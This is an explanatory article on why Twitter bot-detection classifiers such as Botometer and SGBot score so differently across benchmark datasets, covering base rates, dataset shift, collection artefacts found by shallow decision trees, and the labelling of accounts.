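# Why bot-detection classifiers score so differently from one dataset to another

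## What a bot classifier is and how much its scores vary

A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. A bot classifier is a program that examines an account's profile, posts and connections and returns a bot score, a number for how closely the account resembles known bots. Researchers have published dozens of classifiers, most of them for Twitter (renamed X in 2023), largely because its data was once easy for outsiders to download. A classifier that is right about 94% of the accounts in one labelled dataset can be right about only half of those in another, no better than a coin toss. Most of the experiments showing this variation date from 2018 to 2023 and cover the accounts and tools of those years, but researchers using newer models found it again in 2026.

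### What counts as a bot

*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the word "bot" to the 1990s, when programmers used it for web crawlers, chat programs and other small scripts. In the 2000s, security researchers used it for computers that malware had taken over. It came to mean an automated social media account only after Twitter launched in 2006, and the older senses still cause confusion. Scholars of social media sometimes cite the estimate that bots produce more than half of web traffic, but the bots in that estimate are crawlers and scrapers that don't operate on social networks.

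"Social bot" has a broad and a narrow sense. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, use it for any account that is totally or partially automated, and treat "bot" and "social bot" as synonyms. Other researchers reserve it for accounts that pose as people. *Social Bots* (2017) quotes one such definition, in which the program also tries to "emulate and possibly alter" the behaviour of the humans it meets. An openly automated account that posts earthquake alerts is a social bot only in the broad sense.

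Cyborgs are harder to label. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes them as accounts that a human controls at some times and that operate as bots at others. An annotator who counts partial automation will call a cyborg a bot, but, as Cresci and colleagues point out, one who asks only whether the account can hold a conversation will call it human. A detector built to count partial automation will then appear to make mistakes when scored against the second annotator's labels, though the two only define "bot" differently.

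### Who uses classifiers, and how they work

Platforms look for bots to remove spam and manipulation. Social scientists look for them because bots can distort studies of public opinion, or because they are studying the bots themselves, as in research on elections, vaccines and share prices. People outside the platforms have to rely on third-party tools, and the best known is Botometer, from Indiana University. Its makers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), reported in *Botometer 101* that it received about a quarter of a million queries a day and had received more than half a billion since it began.

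Botometer is a supervised classifier, which means it learns from labelled examples, in this case accounts that someone has marked "bot" or "human". Software turns each account into a list of more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile (the length of the screen name, the age of the account, whether it still has the default picture), some describe the text of the posts (the number of verbs and adjectives, the sentiment), and others describe the timing of posts and the network of accounts around the user.

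A model then learns which features go with which label. Botometer uses random forests, which are large sets of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the account is less than two months old or follows far more accounts than follow it, and ends in a vote. Training picks the questions that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans, and gives each tree a different random portion of the data so that the trees do not all make the same mistakes. The share of trees that vote "bot" is the bot score. Botometer's fourth version has one forest for each type of bot in its training data and another for humans, and combines their results.

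The score runs from 0 to 1. The user chooses a threshold and counts every account that scores above it as a bot. A score of 0.7 means only that the account looks more bot-like than one that scores 0.3. Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a 70% chance that the account is a bot.

Other classifiers replace the hand-made features with a language model that processes the text of posts, or with a graph neural network, which combines each account's features with those of the accounts it is linked to. Some detectors learn without labels, for instance by looking for groups of accounts whose activity is synchronized. Supervised classifiers learn from labelled accounts, and researchers need labelled accounts to measure any detector's accuracy. These accounts usually come from the Bot Repository, a public collection that held 18 datasets in 2022. Botometer's fourth version was trained on 14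 varied datasets, including one of 17,882 spam bots with no humans and one of 5,918 celebrities with no bots.

### Measuring right and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 accounts, of which 300 are bots.

| | Classifier answers "bot" | Classifier answers "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Humans | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of accounts classified correctly, or (150 + 650) / 1,000 = 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, or 150 / 200 = 75%. Recall is the share of bots that the classifier flags, or 150 / 300 = 50%. The 50 humans in the "bot" column are false positives.

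F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the classifier labels correctly, which here is (150/300 + 650/700) / 2, or about 71%. A rule that calls every account human has 70% accuracy on these accounts but 50% balanced accuracy, which better reflects how useful the rule is.

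All of these depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Botometer's fourth version has an AUC of 0.99 when Yang and colleagues train it on part of their 14 datasets and test it on the rest. That result doesn't show where to put the threshold, and it applies only to accounts that resemble those in the datasets.

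### Thirty-five methods on nine datasets

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) published the widest comparison of bot classifiers, *TwiBot-22*. They built a dataset of the same name, containing a million Twitter accounts labelled mostly by models guided by 1,000 expert judgements. They then re-implemented 35 detection methods and ran them on TwiBot-22 and on the eight older datasets in the Bot Repository that contained both bots and humans. They used 70% of the accounts in each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for testing. Many results are missing because several older datasets lack the posts or network data that some methods need, and six methods could not run on a dataset as large as TwiBot-22.

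The table below gives the percentage accuracy of two of the methods and of the best method on each dataset. SGBot is a random forest that uses only 20 profile features. The fourth column, calculated from the numbers of bots and humans, is the accuracy of a rule that gives every account the more common label.

| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Always the commoner label | SGBot, retrained | Botometer, as it comes | Best method |
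|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 3,351 | 1,950 | 63.2 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 98.4 |
| gilani-2017 | 1,090 | 1,394 | 56.1 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| cresci-2017 | 10,894 | 3,474 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 98.8 |
| midterm-18 | 42,446 | 8,092 | 84.0 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 99.3 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 7,102 | 6,174 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 88.7 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 353 | 340 | 50.9 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
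| botometer-feedback-2019 | 138 | 380 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| TwiBot-20 | 6,589 | 5,237 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 53.1 | 86.9 |
| TwiBot-22 | 139,943 | 860,057 | 86.0 | 75.1 | 49.9 | 79.7 |

SGBot's score falls from 99.2% on midterm-18 to 75.1% on TwiBot-22. Botometer's falls from 94.2% on cresci-2017 to 49.9% on TwiBot-22, but this drop measures something different from SGBot's.

Feng and colleagues trained SGBot separately on each dataset. Each score comes from a within-dataset test, meaning that the training and test accounts come from the same collection and were labelled the same way. The drop from 99.2% to 75.1% therefore reflects how much better 20 profile features separate the two labels in one collection than in the other. It doesn't measure how an SGBot trained on midterm-18 would perform on other datasets.

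Feng and colleagues ran Botometer without retraining it, so its score depends on how closely a dataset resembles the data it learned from. Its 14 training datasets include Cresci-2017 but not Cresci-2015, TwiBot-20 or TwiBot-22, on which it scored 57.9%, 53.1% and 49.9%. Botometer also scored only 50.0% on botometer-feedback-2019, which was in its training data. That result is weak evidence, though, because the precision and recall listed in the project's code repository, LuoUndergradXJTU's *TwiBot-22* (2022), fit a test of about 36 accounts, 7 of them bots.

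Botometer may not have scored the same accounts as the other methods, because it fetched an account's latest 200 tweets at the time of the query and so could not score accounts that were no longer on Twitter. On midterm-18 its accuracy was 89.5%, its precision 31.2% and its recall 87.9%. These figures imply that about 5% of the accounts it scored were bots, compared with 84% of the dataset. Twitter had probably removed most of the labelled bots by 2022. Labelling every remaining account human would have been about 95% accurate, compared with Botometer's 89.5%.

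On TwiBot-22, Botometer flagged well over half of all accounts as bots, but only 30.8% of those it flagged were labelled bots, which is about what flagging at random would achieve. *BotPercent* (2023), a paper on estimating how many bots a community contains, reports the opposite tendency on TwiBot-22's expert-labelled accounts. Botometer classified so many of them as human that it had slightly higher accuracy than the paper's own method but a much lower F1. A different threshold could explain the reversal, as could the difference between expert and machine-made labels.

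### What the share of bots does to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test accounts are bots. On midterm-18, a classifier that labels every account a bot scores 84.0%, so SGBot's 99.2% is an improvement of about 15 points. On botometer-feedback-2019, the best method is only 4 points more accurate than a classifier that gives every account the same label.

Humans make up 86% of the accounts in TwiBot-22, so a classifier that always answers "human" should be 86% accurate. The best method, a graph neural network called BotRGCN, is 79.7% accurate. Either BotRGCN does worse than always answering "human", or the test accounts are not 86% human.

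The published results settle the question. Call the share of bots among the test accounts *b*, accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*. The bots that a classifier misses make up *b*(1 − *R*) of all accounts, and the humans it wrongly flags make up *bR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together these are all of its errors, 1 − *A*. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

BotRGCN's accuracy of 0.797, precision of 0.748 and recall of 0.468 give a bot share, *b*, of 29.5%. SGBot's figures give 29.4%. NameBot, which judges accounts by username alone, confirms this more directly, because it labelled almost every account human, found 0.03% of the bots and had an accuracy of 70.6%. The test accounts are therefore about 71% human, and always answering "human" scores 70.6%. BotRGCN's advantage over that constant answer is 9 points. Of the 29 methods that ran on TwiBot-22, nine scored 70.7%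 or less, no better than the constant answer.

The released TwiBot-22 data do not fit Feng and colleagues' description of a random split into training, tuning and test accounts, which would have put about 14% bots in each part. Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, drew 2,000 bots and 2,000 humans from the dataset and left each account in its original part. The training part held 39% of the sampled bots and 75% of the sampled humans. Scaled up to the full dataset, these counts imply about 8% bots in the training part, 28% in the tuning part and 29% in the test part. Bots were therefore more than three times as common in the test part as in the part that methods were trained on.

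SGBot's drop looks worse in balanced accuracy, which removes the effect of each dataset's share of bots. Its balanced accuracy is about 98% on midterm-18 and about 60% on TwiBot-22, where it finds only 24% of the bots.

Later studies that use TwiBot-22 often change the mix of accounts again, which changes the baseline. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) uses 30,000 accounts, half bots and half humans, so giving the same answer for every account scores 50% accuracy. In Zhao and Qi's test set, 421 of 585 accounts are bots, so always answering "bot" scores 72.0%. MAG-Bot, their system of several cooperating language models, scored 70.2%. Its F1 was also lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.84 for always answering "bot". MAG-Bot's 70.2% is not directly comparable with BotRGCN's 79.7%, because the two systems were tested on different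 sets of TwiBot-22 accounts.

Feng and colleagues found that methods scored on average 4.8% lower on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20, and suggested that bots had become better at disguise. The drop is much larger when measured against a baseline that gives every account the same label. The best method beats that baseline by 31 points on TwiBot-20 and by 9 on TwiBot-22. Better disguise may explain part of this drop, but so may the labels or a training set with too few bots.

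### Three causes

Class balance accounts for some of the spread in scores. Most of the rest comes from collection artefacts, label noise and dataset shift.

A collection artefact is a trait that separates bots from humans in a dataset only because of how someone gathered the accounts. If the bots come from a seller of fake followers and the humans are celebrities, a classifier can score well by checking whether an account is famous. In cresci-2015, an account's source is closely associated with its label, so *FISSION* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, treats its results there as a comparison within one group of accounts. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) reports that very small decision trees using only a few features come close to the best published scores on most datasets, and attributes the high scores to how the datasets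 were collected and labelled.

Label noise means bots marked as human or humans marked as bots, and it can raise or lower scores. Random mistakes limit how high an accurate classifier can score. If one label in ten is wrong, a classifier that identifies every account correctly will score about 90%. When the mistakes follow a pattern, a classifier can learn the pattern and score higher by repeating the mistakes.

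Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is an account's features and *y* is its label. This distribution can change in three ways.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of account features, *p*(*x*), while the relationship between features and label, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the posts in four datasets and found that the recent datasets had more posts about cryptocurrency and politics, and more aggressive language. A classifier trained on the 2015 accounts had few such posts in its training data, so it has little basis for classifying the accounts that write them.

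**Prior shift** is a change in the share of bots, *p*(*y*), while the distribution of features within each class, bot or human, stays the same. The split of TwiBot-22 is an example, with about 8% bots in training and 29% in the test. The odds that an account is a bot equal the odds implied by the share of bots, multiplied by how many times more common the account's features are among bots than among humans. Going from 8% to 29% multiplies the odds by nearly five. An account whose features would make it 25% likely to be a bot in the training data is therefore more than 60% likely to be one in the test data, yet a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still labels it human. This is consistent with the low recall of SGBot and BotRGCN on TwiBot-22, though hard-to-spot bots and poor labels would also lower recall.

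**Concept shift** is a change in what a label means, so that the same features should get a different label. Cresci and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gallwitz and Kreil that counted automated news-headline accounts as human. Cresci and colleagues define such accounts as bots, so no classifier can match both sets of labels, however good its features are.

In practice, the three usually occur together. Qiao and colleagues trained BotRGCN on cresci-2015 and tested it on TwiBot-20, which differs from cresci-2015 in the age of the accounts, the share of bots and how people labelled the accounts. BotRGCN's accuracy averaged 62.7%, compared with the 85.7% Feng and colleagues measured when they trained and tested it within TwiBot-20. Labelling every account a bot would have scored about 56%.

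## Collecting accounts, and the traces that collection leaves in the data

Nobody outside Twitter had a list of its bots, so outside researchers could not sample them at random. They collected bots from places where they expected to find them, and often collected humans from elsewhere. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, by Chris Hays, Zachary Schutzman and colleagues, describes 28 such collections, some of them combinations of others. Every collection method over-represents some kinds of account, so collection artefacts are likely when a dataset's bots and humans were gathered in different ways.

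### Ways of gathering accounts

A honeypot is a dummy account that researchers set up to attract spammers. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011), in *Seven Months with the Devils*, ran 60 of them on Twitter between December 2009 and August 2010 and caught 36,000 candidate "content polluters", a term that includes spammers and accounts that spread malware. The resulting dataset, known as caverlee-2011, has 22,223 polluters and 19,276 legitimate users. Some polluters may be people who send spam by hand, so "polluter" does not quite mean "bot". Honeypots catch only accounts that approach strangers, so the data over-represent aggressive spammers and miss, for example, bots that only retweet their customers' posts. Yang, Zhang and Gu, in *A Taste of Tweets*, ran honeypots with varied behaviour for five months to learn which targets spammers prefer. If spammers have preferences, differently designed honeypots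 will catch different spammers.

Buying bots gives more certain labels, because the buyer knows what the accounts are for without having to judge their profiles. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are fake followers bought online. They over-represent the accounts sold by whichever vendors the researchers paid, and those accounts vary. Hays and colleagues found a single yes-or-no question that could separate one purchased collection from another with 97% accuracy. The humans in cresci-2015 were instead accounts that had followed @TheFakeProject and passed a CAPTCHA, or had tweeted in Italian with a hashtag about the 2013 election.

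Collecting accounts by hashtag or event brings in people who care about one subject, along with bots aimed at it. The midterm-18 dataset comes from tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections. Yang, Varol and colleagues, who also built SGBot, identified the humans by hand among people active in the discussion, and found the bots by looking for suspicious correlations in when accounts were created and when they tweeted (*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, 2019). The 42,446 bots are therefore mostly ones run in groups, and a bot working alone could easily have escaped notice. Stock-market bots dominate cresci-stock-2018, which comes from tweets with cashtags (stock symbols marked with a dollar sign). The accounts in cresci-rtbust-2019 all retweeted Italian posts during two weeks of June 2018. One spam group in cresci-2017 promoted a candidate for mayor of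 Rome, and its accounts stand out from other spammers because they tweet in Italian.

Bots are easy to find when their owners declare them. The botwiki dataset has 698 accounts from botwiki.org, an archive of bots that post generative art, tweet world holidays and so on. The dataset over-represents harmless automation and has no bots that pose as people.

Famous accounts are an easy source of human examples. Botometer learned from a dataset of celebrities, and another dataset, called verified, contains 1,987 accounts from Twitter's live feed that carried the verified badge. Twitter then gave the badge to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. As Cresci and colleagues point out, social media teams typically manage the accounts of public figures, so these accounts are a poor guide to ordinary users. Researchers also have to pair either dataset with bots from other sources, and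 a classifier can then use signs of fame to tell the humans from the bots. The badge is one of SGBot's features, so Yang and colleagues set it to "false" for every human in the verified dataset, but this did not hide the large followings that tend to come with the badge.

For *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) tried to get more variety by following links outward from 40 seed users in politics, business, entertainment and sports, including Nancy Pelosi, Amazon and the basketball player Stephen Curry. They collected each seed's followers and the accounts it followed, did the same for those accounts, and stopped after three layers. Some seeds were less famous people who had commented on relevant tweets or used relevant hashtags. Even so, the method over-represents accounts with ties to well-known ones, and it can't reach people in small, separate circles.

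For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues started from a single account, that of the AI conference NeurIPS. At each step they took an account's neighbours, picked one trait at random (such as the number of followers or the verified badge) and added six of the neighbours to the dataset by one of two rules. The first rule takes neighbours with the highest, the lowest and some randomly chosen values of the trait. The second favours neighbours unlike the account itself, picking each with a probability proportional to |*u* − *x*|, where *u* is the account's value and *x* is the neighbour's. Both rules add variety by over-sampling extremes. When the trait is the badge, for instance, the first rule takes as many verified neighbours as unverified ones. Of the million accounts in TwiBot-22, 95,398 are verified. That is almost one in ten, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole.

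In a few datasets, the bots and humans come from the same source. For gilani-2017, researchers sampled accounts from Twitter's live feed of posts, within four bands of follower count. Accounts that post often are more likely to appear in that feed. The botometer-feedback-2019 dataset contains accounts that Botometer's users had flagged as wrongly classified. It over-represents hard cases, which helps explain classifiers' low scores on it in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

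### Retweet bots without the usual signs

The signs that researchers associate with bots depend on which bots they have collected. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) studied accounts that had retweeted posts for money in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*. They started with accounts found by Jennifer Golbeck, who had set up a Twitter account with no followers, posted deliberately dull tweets and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. Nobody else had much reason to retweet them, so the accounts that did were almost certainly working for a vendor. By October 2020, when Elmas and colleagues downloaded the accounts' posts, Twitter had suspended many of them and 862 remained. They added 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same customers as these bots, and compared the bots with 27,622 accounts labelled human in older datasets.

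Account age did not help identify these bots. Most of the 862 dated from 2009 to 2013 but became active only in March 2017. Among the suspended accounts, 3,750 had creation dates within the same four days of October 2013, and most of the group stayed quiet until 2015. Only 16% of the bots had ever posted 50 times in a day, compared with 42% of the humans, although some earlier researchers had treated that rate as the mark of a bot. Retweet speed was also misleading, since humans made 4% of their retweets within a minute of the original post and the bots made 1.25%. Of the suspended accounts, 57% had more followers than accounts they followed, even though bots are supposed to follow many accounts and attract few followers.

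Many of the 862 accounts looked human because they had once belonged to real people. Thirty-three users had tweeted that someone had hacked their account, and one complained that they couldn't delete all the retweets. Elmas and colleagues concluded that hijackers had probably taken over these accounts, used them heavily from March to August 2017, and then lost or abandoned them.

The share of retweets did distinguish the bots from the humans, averaging 91% of the bots' posts and 34% of the humans'. A rule based on that share would catch these bots, but Elmas and colleagues warn that on live Twitter it would probably also catch thousands of real people who use their accounts to promote others, such as football fans who only retweet their club.

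The 862 bots in their sample came from particular vendors, and Twitter may already have removed others that were easier to recognise. The humans are also unusual, because they include verified accounts and people whom earlier teams had found through political or financial topics. Cresci-stock-2018 supplied 43% of the humans who mostly retweeted but at most 22% of all the humans. The figure of 42% for humans who have posted 50 times in a day may therefore be too high for Twitter users in general. Even without the comparison to humans, the bots' figures show that a detector looking for new, hyperactive accounts with few followers would miss many paid retweeters.

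### Shallow trees on eleven datasets

If collection leaves strong traces, a very simple classifier should find them. Hays and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets that several peer-reviewed papers had used. They trained decision trees with a depth of four or less, which classify each account using at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has more than a certain number of followers.

For most datasets they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the accounts into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth and rotating until every part had served as the test. TwiBot-20 comes with its own split, so they used that. Each tree could use only the types of feature that the best published model for that dataset had used, so if that model used only profiles, the tree did too. Of the trees at the four depths, they reported the shallowest one whose accuracy and F1 came within 2.5%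 of the best tree's.

The table gives their results in per cent. The second column is calculated from the numbers of bots and humans. The published model's accuracy is calculated from the gap Hays and colleagues report and may be off by a percentage point.

| Dataset | Always the commoner label | Depth of tree | Tree's accuracy | Best published model | Tree's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
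| caverlee-2011 | 54 | 2 | 91 | 99 | 90 |
| yang-2013 | 91 | 4 | 96 | 99 | 79 |
| cresci-2015 | 63 | 3 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| cresci-2017 | 76 | 1 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| gilani-2017 | 57 | 3 | 77 | 86 | 76 |
| midterm-18 | 84 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 53 | 3 | 80 | none found | 80 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 51 | 4 | 71 | 93 | 71 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | 73 | 3 | 80 | 81 | 69 |
| pan-2019 | 50 | 2 | 92 | 95 | 92 |
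| TwiBot-20 | 56 | 1 | 82 | 87 | 80 |

On seven of the ten datasets with a published comparison, the tree scores within five points of the best model. The small gap is most informative on cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-18, where trees with one to three questions reproduce almost all the labels and do far better than always giving the same answer. The pan-2019 dataset looks similar, but it reuses accounts from cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011, so it adds little independent evidence.

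On botometer-feedback-2019, the tree is close to the best model mainly because the best model is weak, scoring 8 points above giving every account the same label. On yang-2013, where 91% of accounts are human, the tree's F1 is 19 points lower than the best model's, but the gap shrinks to 3% when the tree is trained on equal numbers of bots and humans.

The trees fell well short on two datasets, by 9 points on gilani-2017 and by 22 on cresci-rtbust-2019. cresci-rtbust-2019 was collected by looking for accounts with suspicious retweet timing, and the best model uses that timing. Hays and colleagues think a simple timing rule might do much better than their tree, but they did not have the timing data to test it. They found no published result for cresci-stock-2018, though a method in Feng and colleagues' comparison had reached 88.7%, about 9 points above the tree.

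### Three rules and where they came from

A shallow tree is easy to inspect, and three of them can be traced to the way researchers gathered or labelled the accounts.

In cresci-2017, a rule that labels an account human if it has used the word "earthquake" and a bot otherwise is 98% accurate. The dataset's humans were supposed to be a random sample of Twitter users who had shown they were genuine by answering a question. Hays and colleagues looked up several of them and found that each had tweeted the word and then received a reply from an automated account asking for more information. Cresci and his colleagues, who built the dataset, later confirmed that the humans came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through tweets. The bots were promoting apps, Amazon products, job offers and a politician, so their tweets were unlikely to mention earthquakes.

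In caverlee-2011, a decision tree of depth two is 91% accurate, and account creation date is an important feature in it. Hays and colleagues suggest that this is because the spam accounts were collected with honeypots. Twitter suspends spammers and users report them, so spam accounts don't last long, and few of those caught had existed for more than a month before the collection began in December 2009. Legitimate users had joined at many different times. Spam accounts were short-lived, at least in 2010, but a creation date is tied to the calendar, so a rule that treats accounts created after late 2009 as suspicious would flag most people who have joined since.

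A rule that labels verified accounts as human and all others as bots is 82% accurate on TwiBot-20. Verified accounts are common in the dataset because many of the seed accounts belonged to famous people, and famous people follow one another. They are also all labeled human, because Feng and colleagues counted every verified account as genuine before looking at the annotators' votes. This kept verified accounts in the dataset, while other accounts could be dropped if the annotators and the research team failed to agree on them.

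No bot in TwiBot-20 has a badge, so the rule finds 100% of the bots, and a balanced accuracy of 80% means that it correctly labels about 60% of the humans in the test accounts. Those are the humans with a badge, which very few Twitter users had in 2020. SGBot, which uses the badge along with other features, scored 81.9% in Feng and colleagues' own tests, about the same as the badge alone.

### Auditing a dataset

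Hays and colleagues advise researchers to train simple models alongside complex ones, and a 2025 review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, repeats the advice. Combined with the removal of suspect features, it gives a procedure that anyone with a labelled dataset can follow:

1. Train a decision tree of depth one. Compare its balanced accuracy with 50%, which is what a constant answer scores.
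2. Read the question at the top of the tree.
3. Find out how the researchers gathered and labelled the bots and the humans, and decide whether that explains the question.
4. If it does, remove the feature, or remove the accounts that carry the trait.
5. Train the tree and the full classifier again, and see how far their scores fall. Repeat until the best remaining question is weak or has some explanation other than collection.

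The third step takes judgement because a simple rule is not always an artefact. Accounts that sell retweets retweet constantly, so the high share of retweets in Elmas and colleagues' data is a real trait of those bots. The rule is still unsafe because the data has too few human fans for comparison, so it would flag the football fan. The step also depends on good records. In an early version of their paper, Hays and colleagues guessed that the earthquake tweets came from a different project on a similar subject, and they could correct this only because the dataset's creators told them.

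Removing traces of collection from the data often leaves some behind. Yang and colleagues left account age out of SGBot because it reflects when researchers collected the data, and they found that including it made the classifier less accurate. But they kept features such as followers gained per hour since the account's creation, which still carry some information about age. In cresci-2017, at least two different questions can each nearly separate the bots from the humans. One depends on the word "earthquake", so deleting that word leaves the other in place.

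Removing accounts also changes the proportion of bots in a dataset. If about 60% of the humans in TwiBot-20 are verified, removing those verified accounts would raise the share of bots from 56% to about 76%, so comparisons of scores before and after removal should use balanced accuracy.

A dataset that passes the audit may still have artefacts. A tree of depth one will miss a trace spread thinly over dozens of features, or one in data the auditor doesn't have, as may be the case with the retweet times in cresci-rtbust-2019.

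### The reply from Cresci and colleagues

Cresci and colleagues reject much of this criticism, most recently in a version of their paper dated July 2025. Several of them built cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, and others work on Botometer, so they are defending their own datasets and tools.

They object that the comparison is unfair, because a rule that exploits a quirk of one dataset will do well there and fail elsewhere, while a general detector has to handle many kinds of account. They also call the use of the verified badge feature leakage, because the badge helped determine the labels that the classifier is meant to predict. In their view, Hays and colleagues used such rules to exaggerate the weaknesses of serious detectors, though they accept that the rules can reveal biases in a dataset.

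This would be a good objection to a comparison between a one-question tree and off-the-shelf Botometer, but few of the comparisons were like that. For caverlee-2011, yang-2013, cresci-2015 and cresci-rtbust-2019, the best published result comes from the paper that introduced the dataset, so the published model had the same advantage as the tree. Hays and colleagues also state that they are not proposing the trees as working detectors. The badge leaks the label to any model that uses it as a feature, so the leakage is another reason not to trust high scores on TwiBot-20.

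Cresci and colleagues also argue that bots are alike by nature. Bots come in botnets, and one operator creates and runs all the accounts in a botnet for one purpose, so they share peculiar traits. A dataset that includes them will therefore look biased however carefully someone collects it. This is a fair explanation of why the spammers in one group tweet in Italian and those in another link to Amazon, but it explains much less about the three rules. The earthquake rule and the badge rule each work because of an oddity in the human accounts. Only the creation dates in caverlee-2011 are a trait of the bots, and even there the cut-off depends on when the honeypots were running.

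Their most general argument is that nobody can build a complete and unbiased dataset. That would take a uniform random sample of all existing bots, but operators work to stay hidden, and nobody knows how many undiscovered botnets there are or what they look like. This seems right, and it gives reason to doubt that adding more datasets will eventually cover every kind of bot. Hays and colleagues similarly expect little from collecting even many more datasets by the same methods. Dataset builders can still avoid some biases, such as those that come from taking all the human accounts from a single earthquake project.

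Cresci and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that Hays and colleagues generalised too far. Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers, so their results are not evidence about detectors that learn without labels. Other researchers had also published warnings years earlier, and in 2019 Yang and colleagues treated account age as an artefact.

On several widely used benchmarks, a near-perfect score is poor evidence that a classifier can recognise bots, because a decision tree that asks only a few questions scores almost as well. The link between these high scores and how the accounts were collected and labelled is documented for cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20, and likely for caverlee-2011. It is less certain that nearly all the benchmarks have this problem. Hays and colleagues say that the other datasets lead to similar analyses, but they explain only a few of those datasets,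 and the trees did poorly on gilani-2017 and cresci-rtbust-2019. They also claim that classifiers trained on these datasets won't work on new accounts, based mainly on separate experiments in which classifiers trained on one dataset usually did little better than guessing on another.

### Choices that leave fewer traces

The results for the shallow trees suggest that one remedy is to take bots and humans from the same source. The trees were at least 90% accurate on caverlee-2011, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, where the two classes came from different places. They reached only 77% on gilani-2017, 71% on cresci-rtbust-2019 and 80% on cresci-stock-2018, where both classes came from one feed or topic. The comparison covers only six datasets, and wrong labels would also have lowered the trees' scores.

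Drawing both classes from the same source is not enough if researchers then pick out the bots by a single trait. Both classes in midterm-18 come from the same election tweets, but the bots were chosen for their suspiciously similar timing, and one question about an account classifies it with 97% accuracy. A classifier's features should not include any trait that helped to select the bots or label either class.

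Covering several botnets matters more than adding accounts. The 3,750 retweet accounts created within four days in 2013 probably had one owner, so a classifier trained on all of them learns roughly one operator's habits. Cresci and colleagues recommend including several types of bot for this reason. The human accounts need variety too. Elmas and colleagues suggest including people who behave like bots, such as enthusiasts who retweet all day, because a classifier cannot learn to tell the two apart without them.

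Both sides of the dispute agree that researchers should publish how they sampled and labelled their accounts. A useful record would name the source of each class, the collection dates, the rule for picking out the bots, and the accounts the team discarded. Since X ended free data access for researchers in 2023, few teams can gather new accounts to check an old dataset against, so these records may be the only way to learn why a particular word or date separates the dataset's bots from its humans.

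## Labelling accounts as bots or humans

After gathering accounts, researchers have to decide which are bots. Except for bots they bought or an owner declared, they usually have no record of who or what does the posting, so most labels are judgements based on the public profile and posts. A classifier's accuracy is only the share of accounts on which it agrees with those judgements.

### Volunteers, students and researchers

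Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) describe the varol-icwsm dataset in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*. They used an early version of Botometer to score active English-language accounts, drew 300 from each tenth of the score range, and inspected the 3,000 profiles with the help of four volunteers. The annotators saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise instructions, because Varol and colleagues believed that no simple set of rules could decide every case. The annotators labelled each account "human", "bot" or "undecided", taking a little over half a minute per account. The team measured how often the annotators agreed and dropped the undecided accounts. Feng and colleagues count 2,573 accounts in the published dataset, so the annotators may have been unsure about as many as one in seven.

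At least 10% of the accounts went to more than one annotator, and on these, pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *q* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41, which implies a chance agreement of about 58%. Two people would agree about that often if each labelled a random 30% of the accounts as bots (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

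The 75% also gives a rough idea of how accurate each annotator was. If all annotators are equally good and make mistakes independently at a rate *e*, the chance that two of them are both right or both wrong is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Setting this equal to 0.75 gives an *e* of about 0.15, so each annotator would be right about 85% of the time. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower. Varol and colleagues took their figures as grounds for high confidence in the labels, but the overlap between annotators could be as small as 10%, so most labels may be one person's opinion. Agreement was also lower on the accounts with the highest bot scores than on those with the lowest, so the "bot" labels are probably less reliable than the "human" ones.

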